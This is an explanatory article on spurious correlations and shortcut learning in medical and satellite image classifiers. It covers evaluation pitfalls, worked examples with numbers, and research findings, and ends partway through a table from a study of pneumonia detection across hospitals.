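# Spurious correlations in medical and satellite image classifiers: documented failures, detection and mitigation

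## How image classifiers are trained and tested

An image classifier is a program that sorts images into predefined categories. For example, it might label a chest X-ray as pneumonia or no pneumonia, or a square of satellite imagery as forest or cropland. Almost all current classifiers are neural networks, which learn to separate the categories from examples instead of following rules written by a person. Training adjusts the network until its outputs match the labels on a large set of images. The network can use any property of the images that improves the match, including some that are unrelated to lungs or trees.

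Suppose a hospital with very sick patients uses an unusual scanner. In a dataset that includes its images, those with the scanner's distinctive look are more likely to show disease. That look is a *cue*, meaning any property of an image, or of how it was made, that a classifier could use to predict the answer. A white patch on the lung is also a cue, and a better one. The link between the scanner and disease is a *spurious correlation* because it holds in the dataset but is not reliable where doctors will use the classifier. Researchers use several names for the resulting failures, as Delzer and Bender (2026) point out in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*. Clever Hans was a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was using signals unrelated to the sums.

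### Training

A labelled dataset is a collection of images, each with a label giving the answer recorded as correct. In medicine, the label may come from a biopsy, a panel of specialists, or software that extracts diagnoses from written reports. Labels can be wrong, so Tejani, Klontzas and Gatti (2024) prefer the term "reference standard" to "ground truth" in *Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)*, a reporting guideline.

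The network applies a long series of arithmetic operations to an image's pixel values, using millions of adjustable numbers called parameters. The output is a number between 0 and 1, which users read as the probability that the image shows the condition.

To train the network, a developer needs a measure of how wrong it is. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability *p* that the network gave to the correct label. If *p* was 0.9, the error is about 0.11; if *p* was 0.1, the error is about 2.30. Training looks for the parameters that minimise the average over all *n* training images:

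average error = (−ln *p*₁ − ln *p*₂ − … − ln *p*ₙ) / *n*

Training a network to minimise its average error over the training images is called empirical risk minimisation. The computer does this through many small adjustments, each of which lowers the average a little. Every image counts equally in the average, so a kind of image that makes up 1% of the dataset supplies only 1% of the terms. The formula takes only the final probabilities from the network, so a network that reaches 0.9 from the scanner's look has the same error as one that reaches 0.9 from the lung.

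Many developers now start from a *foundation model*, a large network that others have pretrained on broad data and whose features (the internal numbers into which it converts an image) serve many tasks. *Foundation Models for Medical Imaging* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a Stanford research centre coined the term in August 2021. *The Emerging Paradigm of Geospatial Foundation Models* (Cazares, 2026) describes a common method for satellite imagery. Software hides random patches of an image and the network learns to fill them in, which requires no labels. The user then discards the part that filled in the patches, attaches a small new output layer, and trains on a small labelled dataset. Some users adjust the whole network at this stage, while others leave it frozen. *Enhancing Maritime Domain Awareness using Latent Space Representations* (2026) explains that with a frozen network,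 each scene passes through the large network only once and lightweight models work on the stored result. A current example of a foundation model is *Clay v1.5* (2026), an open satellite model with 311 million parameters, which its developers evaluated on 43 benchmarks.

Pretraining reduces the number of labelled images needed, but *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), the Stanford centre's founding report, warned that every model adapted from a foundation model inherits its defects. Pretraining also does not remove spurious correlations from the small labelled dataset used to adapt the model. If sick patients in that dataset tend to be scanned on a different machine from healthy ones, the new output layer trains on that link just as a network trained from scratch would.

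### Splitting the data

Networks this large can memorise their training images, so accuracy on those images is close to worthless as evidence. Several of the networks that Delzer and Bender trained got every training image right and then did badly on new ones. Developers therefore divide the dataset, usually at random, into three parts, in proportions such as 80/10/10:

- They fit the parameters on the *training* images.
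- They use the *validation* images to choose between versions of the network. Delzer and Bender, for instance, made up to 300 passes through the training data and kept the version with the highest validation accuracy.
- They hold back the *test* images until the end, to estimate how the finished classifier does on images that played no part in building it.

All images of one patient should be in the same part of the dataset, as Tejani and colleagues recommend. Otherwise, a network could do well on the test by matching patients to their training images.

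The word "validation" is confusing because in machine learning it means the choosing step, while in medicine people often take it to mean the final test. According to *Inconsistency in the use of the term “validation”*, 58.7% of the papers surveyed used it for the choosing step alone. Tejani and colleagues discourage the word and ask authors to use "internal testing" and "external testing" instead.

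An *internal test* uses held-out images from the same sources as the training images. An *external test* uses images from sources that contributed nothing to training, such as another hospital. Some reviewers use a looser definition. *Imaging-Based AI for Predicting Pathological Complete Response in Esophageal Cancer* (2026) counts patients from a different institution or a different time period as external. A later batch from the same hospital has new patients, but the scanner, the staff and their habits may be unchanged, so testing on it gives little evidence of how the classifier will perform elsewhere. External tests can be scarce even under a loose definition. *A systematic review of artificial intelligence in radiotherapy associated cardiovascular toxicity* found them in only 11 of 34 imaging studies.

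### Measuring performance

Call a case positive if it has the condition and negative if it does not. *Sensitivity* is the share of positive cases that the classifier flags, or true positives / (true positives + false negatives). *Specificity* is the share of negative cases that it clears, or true negatives / (true negatives + false positives). *Prevalence* is the share of all cases that have the condition. Accuracy, the share of all cases that the classifier gets right, follows from these:

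accuracy = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × specificity

When the condition is rare, the second term is nearly the whole of it.

The network outputs a probability, and a case is flagged if that probability is above a chosen threshold. Raising the threshold generally lowers sensitivity and raises specificity. On the same images, the chest X-ray classifier in *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning–Based Automated Detection Algorithm* had a sensitivity of 0.951 and a specificity of 0.750 at a threshold of 0.16, and a sensitivity of 0.920 and a specificity of 0.950 at a threshold of 0.46.

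The *AUC*, or "area under the curve", measures performance without requiring a choice of threshold. The curve plots sensitivity against the share of negative cases wrongly flagged, at every possible threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative one, with ties counting as half. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The chest X-ray classifier reached 0.965.

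AUC hardly changes with prevalence, as *Area under the ROC Curve has the most consistent evaluation* found in a comparison of measures, so it is convenient for comparing datasets. But it can make a classifier look better than it is when the condition is rare, as *Metrics reloaded* (2022) points out about screening. For example, if 500 of 1,000 patients are ill, a classifier with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity raises 500 alarms, of which 450 are correct. If only 50 are ill, the AUC is the same, but about two-thirds of the alarms are false (95 of 140).

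### How the images are made

*Acquisition* covers how an image was made: the site, device, settings, operator, date and processing. Most of these factors leave some trace in the pixels.

An X-ray machine sends radiation through the body to a detector, and dense tissue appears pale because it absorbs more of the radiation. The image also depends on the tube current, the detector and any solid object in the way, such as the marker for left or right, or a chest drain. An MRI scanner places the body in a strong magnetic field, sends in radio pulses and records the signal that returns. The pulse sequence and the manufacturer's design affect the contrast. A skin photograph depends on the camera, the lighting and anything the clinician drew on the skin or placed beside the mole. For a pathology slide, a technician preserves a piece of tissue, slices it thinly, stains it and scans it, and each step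 can change the colour. Among the slides that Delzer and Bender used, one hospital's are pinkish and the other's are more purple. Software may then resize the image or change the range of brightness that it displays.

Artefacts are common in breast X-rays. *Radio-opaque artefacts in digital mammography* (2024) reports circular skin markers in 4,905 (22%) of 22,012 hand-labelled images, compression structures in 6% and implants in 8%. These artefacts become a problem for a classifier when their presence correlates with the label.

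Satellite images come from two kinds of instrument. One kind, the optical sensor, is passive and mostly records reflected sunlight, according to NASA's *Remotely Sensing Our Planet*. The optical instruments on Landsat and Sentinel-2, two widely used series of satellites, measure visible, near-infrared and short-wave infrared light. The height of the sun, the season, haze, cloud and the bands a sensor measures all affect the image.

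Radar is an active sensor that sends out a pulse and records the echo, which allows it to image ground under cloud. A resolution of 10 metres at a wavelength of 5 centimetres would require an antenna about 4,250 metres long, according to NASA's *What is Synthetic Aperture Radar?*. Synthetic aperture radar instead combines a sequence of readings from a short antenna. The brightness of a place in the image depends on the ground, the wavelength, the angle of view and the polarisation (the plane in which the wave oscillates). Calm water appears black, rough surfaces appear bright, and mountaintops seem to tip towards the sensor, according to Alaska Satellite Facility's *SAR*. The tilt therefore shows which side the satellite looked from. A grainy pattern called speckle covers the whole image. Unlike random noise, speckle repeats when the acquisition conditions are identical, so it can carry information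 about the conditions of a particular pass. Later processing includes calibration, speckle filtering and terrain correction, and different choices in these steps can introduce further differences between images.

### A ruler beside the mole

Suppose a skin clinic collects 1,000 photos of moles, 500 malignant and 500 benign. Its doctors tend to place a ruler beside moles that worry them, so a ruler appears in 450 of the malignant photos and 50 of the benign ones. These numbers are invented, but *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) lists surgical skin markings among the cues that studies have found real classifiers exploit.

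A classifier that labels a mole malignant if the image contains a ruler, and benign if it doesn't, correctly classifies the 450 malignant moles with a ruler and the 450 benign moles without one. It is right about 900 of the 1,000 moles, an accuracy of 90%, without using any information about the moles themselves.

| Test images | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random test split of the clinic's own dataset | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.90 |
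| Clinic without rulers, 5% malignant | 0% | 100% | 95% | 0.50 |
| Clinic with a ruler in every photograph, 5% malignant | 100% | 0% | 5% | 0.50 |

A random test split will not reveal that a classifier relies on rulers to identify malignant lesions, because the test photographs share the flaw of the training data. If the developer holds back 200 photographs, a ruler will appear in about 90 of the 100 malignant cases and about 10 of the 100 benign ones. A classifier that detects only rulers will therefore be about 90% accurate on this test, and adding more photographs from the same clinic would only make that estimate more precise. Testing on photographs from another clinic is more likely to expose the problem, provided that the doctors there do not tend to use rulers in the same cases.

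Average accuracy can hide a complete failure to detect cancer. Suppose the rule is then used in a clinic that uses no rulers and where 5% of moles are malignant. Of 1,000 patients, 50 have cancer. The rule calls every mole benign, so it misses all 50 cancers but is right about the other 950 patients, and its accuracy rises to 95%. A classifier that judged the moles themselves, with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, would find 45 of the 50 cancers but have an accuracy of only 90%.

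The rule's AUC was 0.90 in the original clinic, and the problem showed only when it fell to 0.50 in the new one. Measuring accuracy by *group*, meaning the cases that share one label and one value of the cue, would have revealed the problem in the original clinic. Of the four groups here, the rule scores 0% on two: malignant moles without a ruler and benign moles with one. Its *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on the lowest-scoring group, is therefore zero even in the original clinic. To measure this, however, somebody has to think of rulers first and record which photographs have them. Convention also influences the choice of metric. *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (Reinke, Tizabi and colleagues, 2023) looked at 138 image-analysis competitions and found that 24% of them based the choice on common practice.

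Delzer and Bender trained a real network on data with the same kind of flaw. From Camelyon17, a public collection of microscope images with and without breast cancer metastases, they drew 1,000 images from two hospitals so that the hospital matched the label in 98% of cases. The network trained on 800 of these and scored 99.0% on the other 200, the validation images. On a test set of 6,800 images, divided equally among the four combinations of hospital and label, it scored 55.3% overall and 9.2% in the worst group. The validation results gave only a faint warning of this, because the network made just two errors, on the only two images in one of the groups.

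## What makes a correlation spurious, and why training exploits it

In an invented example, a ruler in a photograph predicts cancer at one clinic but not at another. Almost everyone would call that link spurious, but researchers give different reasons, and those reasons lead to different conclusions about less obvious cues. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, reviewed 287 papers on the subject. Only 12 of them (4%) used the standard statistical meaning, a correlation that is not causal. Of the 287 papers, 44% called a correlation spurious because it does not hold on new data, 36% because the cue is irrelevant to the task, 28% because using it does harm, and 18% because a person would not use it. Some papers gave more than one reason.

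### Six terms that are easy to confuse

In these diagrams an arrow means "influences": if someone changed the thing at its tail, the thing at its head would tend to change.

- *Confounder*: scanner's look ← hospital → disease. A hospital that owns an unusual scanner and receives sicker patients influences both the image and the label, and so links them.
- *Spurious correlation*: scanner's look — disease. This is the unreliable link that results.
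- *Shortcut*: scanner's look → classifier's output. The trained classifier actually uses the link.
- *Label leakage*: diagnosis → mark on the image. The cue exists because somebody already knew the answer, as when a radiologist draws an arrow pointing at a tumour.
- *Batch effect*: batch → look of the image. Slides that a laboratory stained on the same day share a tint.
- *Distribution shift*: any difference between the training data and the data in use, whether in an arrow or in how common something is.

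A batch effect is harmless to a classifier as long as every batch has the same mix of labels. If a laboratory stains all its cancers on Monday and all its healthy tissue on Tuesday, any difference in tint between the two days becomes spuriously correlated with the diagnosis. In machine learning, "leakage" can also mean that test images influence training, for example because one patient appears in both the training and test sets.

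A spurious correlation in the data becomes a shortcut when a trained classifier relies on it. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small network to tell stars from moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the other two corners. At least three rules would fit these images and pass an internal test: judging by shape, counting white pixels (the moons were smaller), and checking position. The network's accuracy fell to chance when the researchers moved the shapes around, which showed that it had used position.

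Many machine-learning papers use "confounder" for the cue itself. In *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, Steinmann, Divo and colleagues (2024) recommend keeping the term's causal meaning, and their example shows why. A waterbird's body influences both where it lives and whether biologists class it as a waterbird, so the confounder that links the watery background to the label is the bird's body, which is what a classifier should look at.

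Spurious correlations can also arise without a confounder. Some come from the way people collect images. For example, if a photographer who signs every picture contributes only waterbirds, the signature becomes correlated with waterbirds. Selection can have a similar effect in medicine. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) notes that doctors order a biopsy only for moles that look suspicious, so a dataset with biopsy labels does not represent moles in general. In a small dataset, chance alone can produce a correlation.

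Distribution shift has several subtypes. Castro and colleagues imagine a brain-tumour program whose developers used a powerful research scanner and mostly older patients. Moving it to ordinary hospital scanners is an acquisition shift, and moving it to younger patients is a population shift. A change in how common the disease is would be a prevalence shift. In a *covariate shift*, the images change but the probability of each label given the image stays the same, which *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) writes as follows, with *s* for the source of the training data and *t* for the target:

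P*ₛ*(image) ≠ P*ₜ*(image), P*ₛ*(label | image) = P*ₜ*(label | image)

A shift exposes a shortcut when it changes the probability of the label given the cue. In the invented clinic, 90% of moles photographed with a ruler were malignant, compared with 5% in the clinic that put a ruler in every photograph.

### Three ways to define "spurious"

The simplest definition is statistical and calls a cue spurious if the label's frequency varies with the cue, or P(label | cue) ≠ P(label). Anyone can check this from the dataset alone. But both a white patch on the lung and the look of a particular scanner's images can meet this definition, so it doesn't distinguish legitimate cues from spurious ones.

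*Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) adds two conditions: the cue must be "non-predictive" of the label, and it must appear with more than one label. Checking the first condition requires knowledge from outside the dataset, because within the dataset the cue does predict the label. The second condition lets researchers sort images into groups and measure worst-group accuracy, but it excludes cues that accompany the label in every image, which are the most dangerous kind. Steinmann and colleagues argue for this reason that the strength of a correlation should not decide whether it is spurious.

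Under the causal definition, a correlation is spurious if neither variable influences the other. Bell and Wang use an example to argue that this definition isn't always useful. The phase of the moon influences both the tides and the brightness of the night, so the correlation between tides and brightness is spurious in this sense. Yet predicting the tide from the brightness of the night might work fairly well, and could keep working, because the moon will continue to influence both in the same way.

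Whether an image feature causes the label also depends on how the label was produced. Castro and colleagues propose asking whether the label would have been different if someone had edited the image before it was labelled. A biopsy result would stay the same, because the disease influences the image and not the reverse. A dermatologist's verdict of "suspicious" from a photograph could well change. If a ruler in the photograph made the dermatologist more suspicious, the ruler would be a cause of that label, even though it does not cause cancer.

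A third approach calls a correlation spurious for a particular use if P(label | cue) there differs enough from its value in the training data to mislead the classifier. The same correlation can therefore be spurious for a classifier that must work on another continent but not for one that must work only in the next city. This definition fits the practical problem best, but it requires somebody to specify the use, which Bell and Wang found that researchers rarely do. They also point out that no correlation holds under every conceivable change, so requiring correlations to hold everywhere would make all of them spurious.

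Even a reliable correlation can be objectionable. Online abuse disproportionately targets some minorities, so the link between abuse and mentions of those groups is stable. But a filter that uses this link will penalize innocent posts that mention those groups.

### Hard cases

Suppose that 30% of the patients X-rayed for pneumonia at one hospital have it, and 3% at another. A good radiologist takes these rates into account. If a sign appears in 80% of patients with pneumonia and 20% of those without it, finding it multiplies the odds of pneumonia by four. The probability of pneumonia is then 63% at the first hospital and 11% at the second. A classifier that recognises the hospital from the image can make the same adjustment, which makes its answers more accurate.

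The adjustment is risky because it is hidden and fixed. If the first hospital's rate falls to 3%, the classifier will still output 63% where 11% is right, and it may apply the old rate to a third hospital that has the same scanner. Pooled results can also make the classifier look better than it is. With equal numbers of patients from the two hospitals, a score based only on the hospital has an AUC of 0.74 overall but 0.50 within each hospital. Giving the classifier the rate as a separate number that staff can see and update would keep the benefit and remove most of the risk.

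A pneumothorax is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, which doctors often release through a tube called a chest drain. The causal diagram is a chain, disease → diagnosis → drain. Because the disease leads to the drain and there is no confounder, the causal definition does not count the drain as a spurious cue. But the patients who most need the classifier have not been diagnosed yet, so they have no drain. Steinmann and colleagues describe the general pattern, in which the link between A and C in a chain A → B → C becomes unreliable once something other than A sets B. Here, a missed diagnosis sets B to "no". The drain would be quite good evidence for a different task, such as counting past cases in an archive.

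Background can be informative without being decisive. Waterbirds do live near water, and Steinmann and colleagues note that the background is spurious if the task is to classify birds by their bodies, but relevant if the task is to classify them by habitat. Some satellite categories are defined partly by surroundings, as when analysts count a building as flood-damaged because water stands around it. People also use background. According to Geirhos and colleagues, they react faster to an object in its expected setting, but their accuracy drops much less than a network's when that setting is missing. This suggests that the problem is how much weight networks give the background. A classifier can reasonably use water to decide a doubtful case, but water should not override a clear view of a landbird.

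| Cue | Statistical definition | Causal definition | Relative to use |
|---|---|---|---|
| White patch on the lung | Spurious | Not spurious | Reliable in most uses |
| Hospital's disease rate | Spurious | Spurious | Reliable in the same hospitals while their rates hold |
| Chest drain | Spurious | Not spurious | Spurious for undiagnosed patients, reliable for searching archives |
| Water behind a bird | Spurious | Spurious | Reliable where birds keep to their usual habitats |

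### Is a cue legitimate wherever it keeps predicting?

The hospital and the scenery both suggest a permissive view, which one can set out as an argument:

1. The purpose of a classifier is to be right as often as possible about the cases it meets.
2. If a cue predicts the label among those cases, a classifier that weighs the cue correctly is right at least as often as one that ignores it.
3. The number of right answers does not depend on why the cue predicts.
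4. So using the cue is legitimate wherever it keeps predicting.

This argument has good support. Premise 2 follows from probability theory, since correctly weighed information cannot lower the best achievable accuracy. The tides and the moonlight support premise 3. Bombari and Mondelli (2025) make the same point in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, noting that a blue background is useful for classifying photographs of boats as long as boats tend to have one. It is a weak objection that a doctor would not use the cue, since many developers hope to do better than doctors.

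Premise 1 is weaker than it looks because it treats all errors as equal. The ruler rule classified 90% of the moles at the original clinic correctly. But the clinic's doctors placed rulers beside moles that worried them, so the cancers the rule missed tended to be ones the doctors had not suspected. Such a classifier is of little use to doctors, however accurate it is, because it repeats what they already suspect.

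The main objection to the words "keeps predicting" is that the correlation may not last. Biology links a tumour to its appearance, but a clinic's habits link it to a ruler, and those habits can change without anyone telling the developer. The resulting failure may also go unnoticed because, as Castro and colleagues point out, new patients' images do not come with correct labels.

Developers often never check. Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis*, could confirm an independent external test in only 173 of 705 studies (24.5%). The argument therefore applies only to a cue whose reliability someone monitors, such as a disease rate that staff update, and not to one that a network picked up without anyone's knowledge.

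A spurious cue can also keep a network from learning the intended task, even when the cue holds. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) discusses a thought experiment about a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in every position. A network can fit the whole book by learning to follow the arrows. This would be harmless if the network also learned chess, but once it can follow the arrows, nothing in its training pushes it to do so.

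### Why the most accurate rule follows the cue

Training rewards only agreement between outputs and labels, so a small calculation can show which rule it favours. Suppose that half of the cases are positive, that a true sign, such as a shadow on the lung, agrees with the label 80% of the time, and that a cue, such as the look of the scanner's images, agrees 95% of the time. Suppose also that the sign and the cue are independent given the label, so that among positive cases, and among negative ones, the sign is wrong equally often whether the cue is right or wrong.

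The best way to combine independent pieces of evidence is to add their log-odds, which serve as weights:

weight of the sign = ln(0.80 / 0.20) = 1.39

weight of the cue = ln(0.95 / 0.05) = 2.94

Each piece of evidence adds its weight to the score if it points to "positive" and subtracts it if it points to "negative". The classifier answers "positive" if the total is above zero. The cue's weight (2.94) is larger than the other weight (1.39), so the classifier follows the cue whenever the two pieces of evidence disagree.

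| Sign | Cue | Cases per 1,000 in training | Score in favour of the correct label | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 760 | +4.3 | Right |
| Wrong | Right | 190 | +1.6 | Right |
| Right | Wrong | 40 | −1.6 | Wrong |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | −4.3 | Wrong |

The combined rule is right in about 950 of 1,000 training cases, and no other rule based on these two features does better. It is right half the time in a place where the cue is random. A classifier that used the sign alone would be right 80% of the time in both places, but training would not produce it because its average loss, the quantity that training minimises, is 0.50, against 0.16 for the combined rule.

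The combined rule's accuracy equals the share of cases in which the cue is right. Relying on the cue therefore improves accuracy if the cue "keeps predicting" the label more than 80% of the time in use, and reduces accuracy below that. Stronger evidence would also help, since two independent signs of the same quality have a joint weight of 2.77, still less than the cue's, but three have a joint weight of 4.16 and can outweigh it.

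Where the cue is random, the combined rule is also overconfident. Its average error rises to 1.16, worse than the 0.69 a classifier would get by always predicting 50%. Its AUC is still 0.65 rather than 0.50 because the sign contributes to the score, although the classifier gives it too little weight.

*Gradient Starvation* reports much the same thing in experiments with real networks on Colored MNIST, where the task is to tell handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9. The dataset's designers deliberately made a quarter of the labels wrong, so a classifier that uses only the digit's shape can match the label at most 75% of the time. They also coloured the digits so that colour agreed with the label in 90% of one part of the training data and 80% of the other.

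An ordinary network reached 91.1% accuracy on the training images. When the researchers reversed the colours, so that colour agreed with the label only 10% of the time, its accuracy fell to 23.7%. A network that saw the digits in grey scored 73.5% on the training images and 73.0% on the test images. The relevant features here are noisier than the spurious ones, which Steinmann and colleagues list among the general reasons networks learn shortcuts.

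### Simplicity bias

In the calculation, training favored the cue because it was more accurate. Networks can also learn to rely on a simpler cue that is no more accurate than the alternatives, or even less accurate. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly et al., 2020) measures a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces needed in the boundary between the two classes. A feature needs one piece if its values are high for one class and low for the other, and four if the classes alternate across five bands of values.

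In one of their experiments, each image consisted of two small pictures stacked together, a handwritten digit and a vehicle. One class paired the digit 0 with a car, and the other paired the digit 1 with a truck. Either picture alone was enough to do the task well, and a network that saw only the vehicles reached 95.4% accuracy.

Four well-known types of network, trained on the combined images, all reached 100% accuracy. The researchers then shuffled the vehicles among the test images so that they no longer matched the labels, and the networks' outputs hardly changed. Shuffling the digits destroyed their performance, because the networks had relied on the digits and ignored the vehicle half of every image.

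A second experiment gave networks one simple feature that could predict the label 95% of the time and many complex features that could each predict it 100% of the time. The networks used only the simple feature and scored about 95% on the test. When the researchers removed it, the networks reached 100%, so they were able to learn the complex features. By the log-odds calculation, a perfect feature should always outweigh a 95% one. Simplicity bias can therefore reduce accuracy even on data just like the training data. Shah and colleagues also proved that, on one stylised dataset, a network with one hidden layer comes to depend almost entirely on the simplest feature.

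All these datasets are artificial, and it is unclear how far the result carries over to X-rays. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, explain that earlier studies used semi-synthetic images because nobody had a general definition of a "feature". It is hard to say which of two cues in a real image is simpler, and the answer also depends on the network. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image, could not have used the position of the stars and moons.

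Simplicity isn't the whole explanation either, since Steinmann and colleagues cite a case in which networks learned a shortcut that was not inherently easier. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) also found that simplicity bias can harm performance on a group of cases that is merely harder to learn, even when the data are balanced and contain no obvious shortcut.

### Gradient starvation

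Gradient starvation is a proposed explanation of how simplicity bias arises. During training, each image influences the next adjustment to the network in proportion to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the network currently gives to the correct label. An image that the network already classifies correctly with high confidence therefore has almost no influence, even if that confidence comes from a spurious feature.

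In the log-odds example, this reduces the push towards learning the sign by about four-fifths. At the start, *p* is 0.5 for every image. The sign is right in 80% of images and wrong in 20%, so the average push towards using it is 0.5 × (0.80 − 0.20) = 0.30. If the network learns the cue first, 1 − *p* falls to 0.05 in 95% of images and rises to 0.95 in the other 5%, for an average of 0.095. The average push towards the sign is then 0.095 × 0.60 = 0.057.

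Half of that remaining push comes from the images in which the cue is wrong. A large network can memorise these exceptions, and then their influence disappears too. Steinmann and colleagues mention such memorisation as one reason why very large networks are especially prone to shortcuts.

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) coined the term "gradient starvation" for the way frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. Under the formal definition in *Gradient Starvation*, feature *i* starves feature *j* if making *i* stronger lowers the trained network's response to *j*. The paper proves that this happens whenever two features differ in strength and the network's learning of one is coupled to its learning of the other. The proof assumes two classes, two features, and a network so wide that its output is nearly a linear function of its parameters.

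A simple experiment in the same paper also had two classes and two features, but it used a network of ordinary width. The researchers trained the network on points in a plane, where the two classes formed interlocking crescents, and it learned a curved boundary that used both directions. When they moved the crescents just far enough apart for a straight line to fit between them, the network used only the horizontal direction and its boundary ran very close to the points. Longer training, a different optimiser and several standard remedies for overfitting made no difference.

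According to the paper, starvation can prevent overfitting by making the network ignore weaker features, provided the dominant feature still predicts the label in new data. The paper's evidence from photographs is more ambiguous. A network that separated blond from dark hair in celebrity photographs was right 94.6% of the time on average but only 40.4% for blond men, its worst group. Starvation would explain this gap, but blond men made up just 0.85% of the training images, and that alone might explain it.

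### Regularisation and very large networks

Developers usually add a penalty for large parameters to the training error. This penalty, called regularisation, often improves results on new images. Bombari and Mondelli worked out how it affects spurious correlations in linear regression, where the output is a weighted sum of the inputs. Each of their inputs has a core part, such as a boat, and a spurious part, such as the blue background. The label depends only on the core part, plus noise, but the two parts are correlated.

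To measure the model's reliance on the blue background, they keep it and replace the core part of the image with an unrelated one, such as a truck. They then calculate the covariance between the model's output and the original label, "boat". Any positive value must come from the background.

Without a penalty, and with enough data to determine the weights, the expected reliance on the background is exactly zero, because the core part contains all the information about the label. In the log-odds example, by contrast, the cue supplied information that the sign lacked.

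Adding a penalty on the squares of the weights makes the classifier rely on the blue that accompanies the boat, because spreading weight across the two lowers the penalty. As a rough illustration, if two inputs are nearly identical, a weight of 1 on the first gives a penalty of 1² = 1, while a weight of ½ on each gives ¼ + ¼ = ½ and almost the same output. If the penalty is made very strong, the reliance eventually disappears, but only because all the outputs shrink towards zero.

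Bombari and Mondelli prove that, with enough data, the penalty that gives the lowest error on an internal test lies in the range where reliance is positive and still rising with the penalty. A developer who chooses the penalty in the usual way, by testing on held-out images from the same source, will therefore get a model that relies somewhat on the background.

Their other main result concerns models with far more parameters than training images. They studied a simplified network in which the first layer is random and only the output layer learns. Such a model behaves like linear regression with an effective penalty of

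(2*d* / *n*) × (*b* / *a*) + (2*d* / (*a* × *m*)) × λ

where λ is the penalty that the developer chose, 2*d* is the number of inputs, *n* the number of training images and *m* the number of parameters. The other two numbers describe the function that each unit applies to its input: *a* measures how linear it is and *b* how non-linear. As *m* grows, the second term vanishes but the first does not. So the model acts as if it had a penalty, and relies on the background, even if the developer sets λ to zero. For one common function, with 800 inputs and 2,000 examples, the effective penalty was about 0.05.

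The theory also defines a simple image background as one whose pixels vary together in a few regular patterns, as in an expanse of blue. When the researchers made the backgrounds of real boat and truck photographs less regular, reliance on the background fell. The models they analysed are much simpler than a modern classifier, although in their experiments an ordinary two-layer network showed the same reliance without a penalty.

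### Frequency shortcuts

Some cues are nearly invisible, such as the balance of spatial frequencies in an image. Low frequencies are broad changes in brightness, such as the outline of a lung, and high frequencies are fine detail, such as grain. Noise and noise-reduction software change this balance, often too subtly for a person to notice.

In *Exploring connections of spectral analysis and transfer learning in medical imaging*, Lu, Juodelyte and colleagues (2024) tested whether networks pick up such changes. They pretrained one network on everyday photographs (ImageNet) and an identical one on medical scans (RadImageNet). They then trained both to tell malignant from benign lung nodules on CT scans and injured from healthy knee ligaments on MRI, using only 375 images for each task.

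To create a shortcut, the researchers added noise to CT images, or applied noise reduction to MRI images, in a chosen share of the positive training cases. In one test, they applied the same change to all the negative cases instead, so that a network relying on it would give the wrong answer. The network pretrained on everyday photographs did much worse than the other on this test, although the two did about equally well on images that followed the training pattern.

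The researchers traced this to what they call a network's learning priority, meaning the frequencies at which small changes to the image most affect its error. The ImageNet network was most sensitive to middle and high frequencies, where the artefacts were concentrated, while the RadImageNet network was more sensitive to low frequencies. These preferences largely persisted after training on medical tasks. The choice of pretrained network can therefore affect which shortcuts a classifier learns, even though the pretraining images have no labels for the medical task.

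Changing the pretraining images changed the outcome, which is better evidence than the match alone. When Lu and colleagues boosted the high frequencies in RadImageNet before pretraining, the resulting network learned the shortcut. When they removed the fine detail from ImageNet, the network relied on the shortcut about as little as the original RadImageNet network, or less. The second comparison is less clean because blurring made similar objects indistinguishable, so the researchers had to merge ImageNet's 1,000 categories into three.

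## Hospital and department as predictors of disease

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) is the best-known demonstration that a neural network can use the hospital as a clue to disease. The study used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems: the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and a network of hospitals in Indiana.

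| Hospital system | Radiographs | Average age of patients | Radiographs with pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 112,120 | 46.9 | 1,353 (1.2%) |
| Mount Sinai | 42,396 | 63.2 | 14,515 (34.2%) |
| Indiana | 3,807 | 49.6 | 39 (1.0%) |

Pneumonia was nearly 30 times as common in the Mount Sinai images as in the others. Most of those images came from portable machines, which staff wheel to patients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, while all the Indiana images came from outpatients. The labels differed too. Software assigned the Mount Sinai labels from radiologists' written reports and counted a case as positive even if the report mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility. The gap in prevalence therefore reflects both sicker patients and a labelling convention, and a network can exploit either.

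### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

The researchers trained one network on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both. They kept all of a patient's images in the same data split and used the Indiana images only for external testing. The table gives each network's AUC for pneumonia.

| Training images | NIH test | Mount Sinai test | Both together | Indiana test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
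| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

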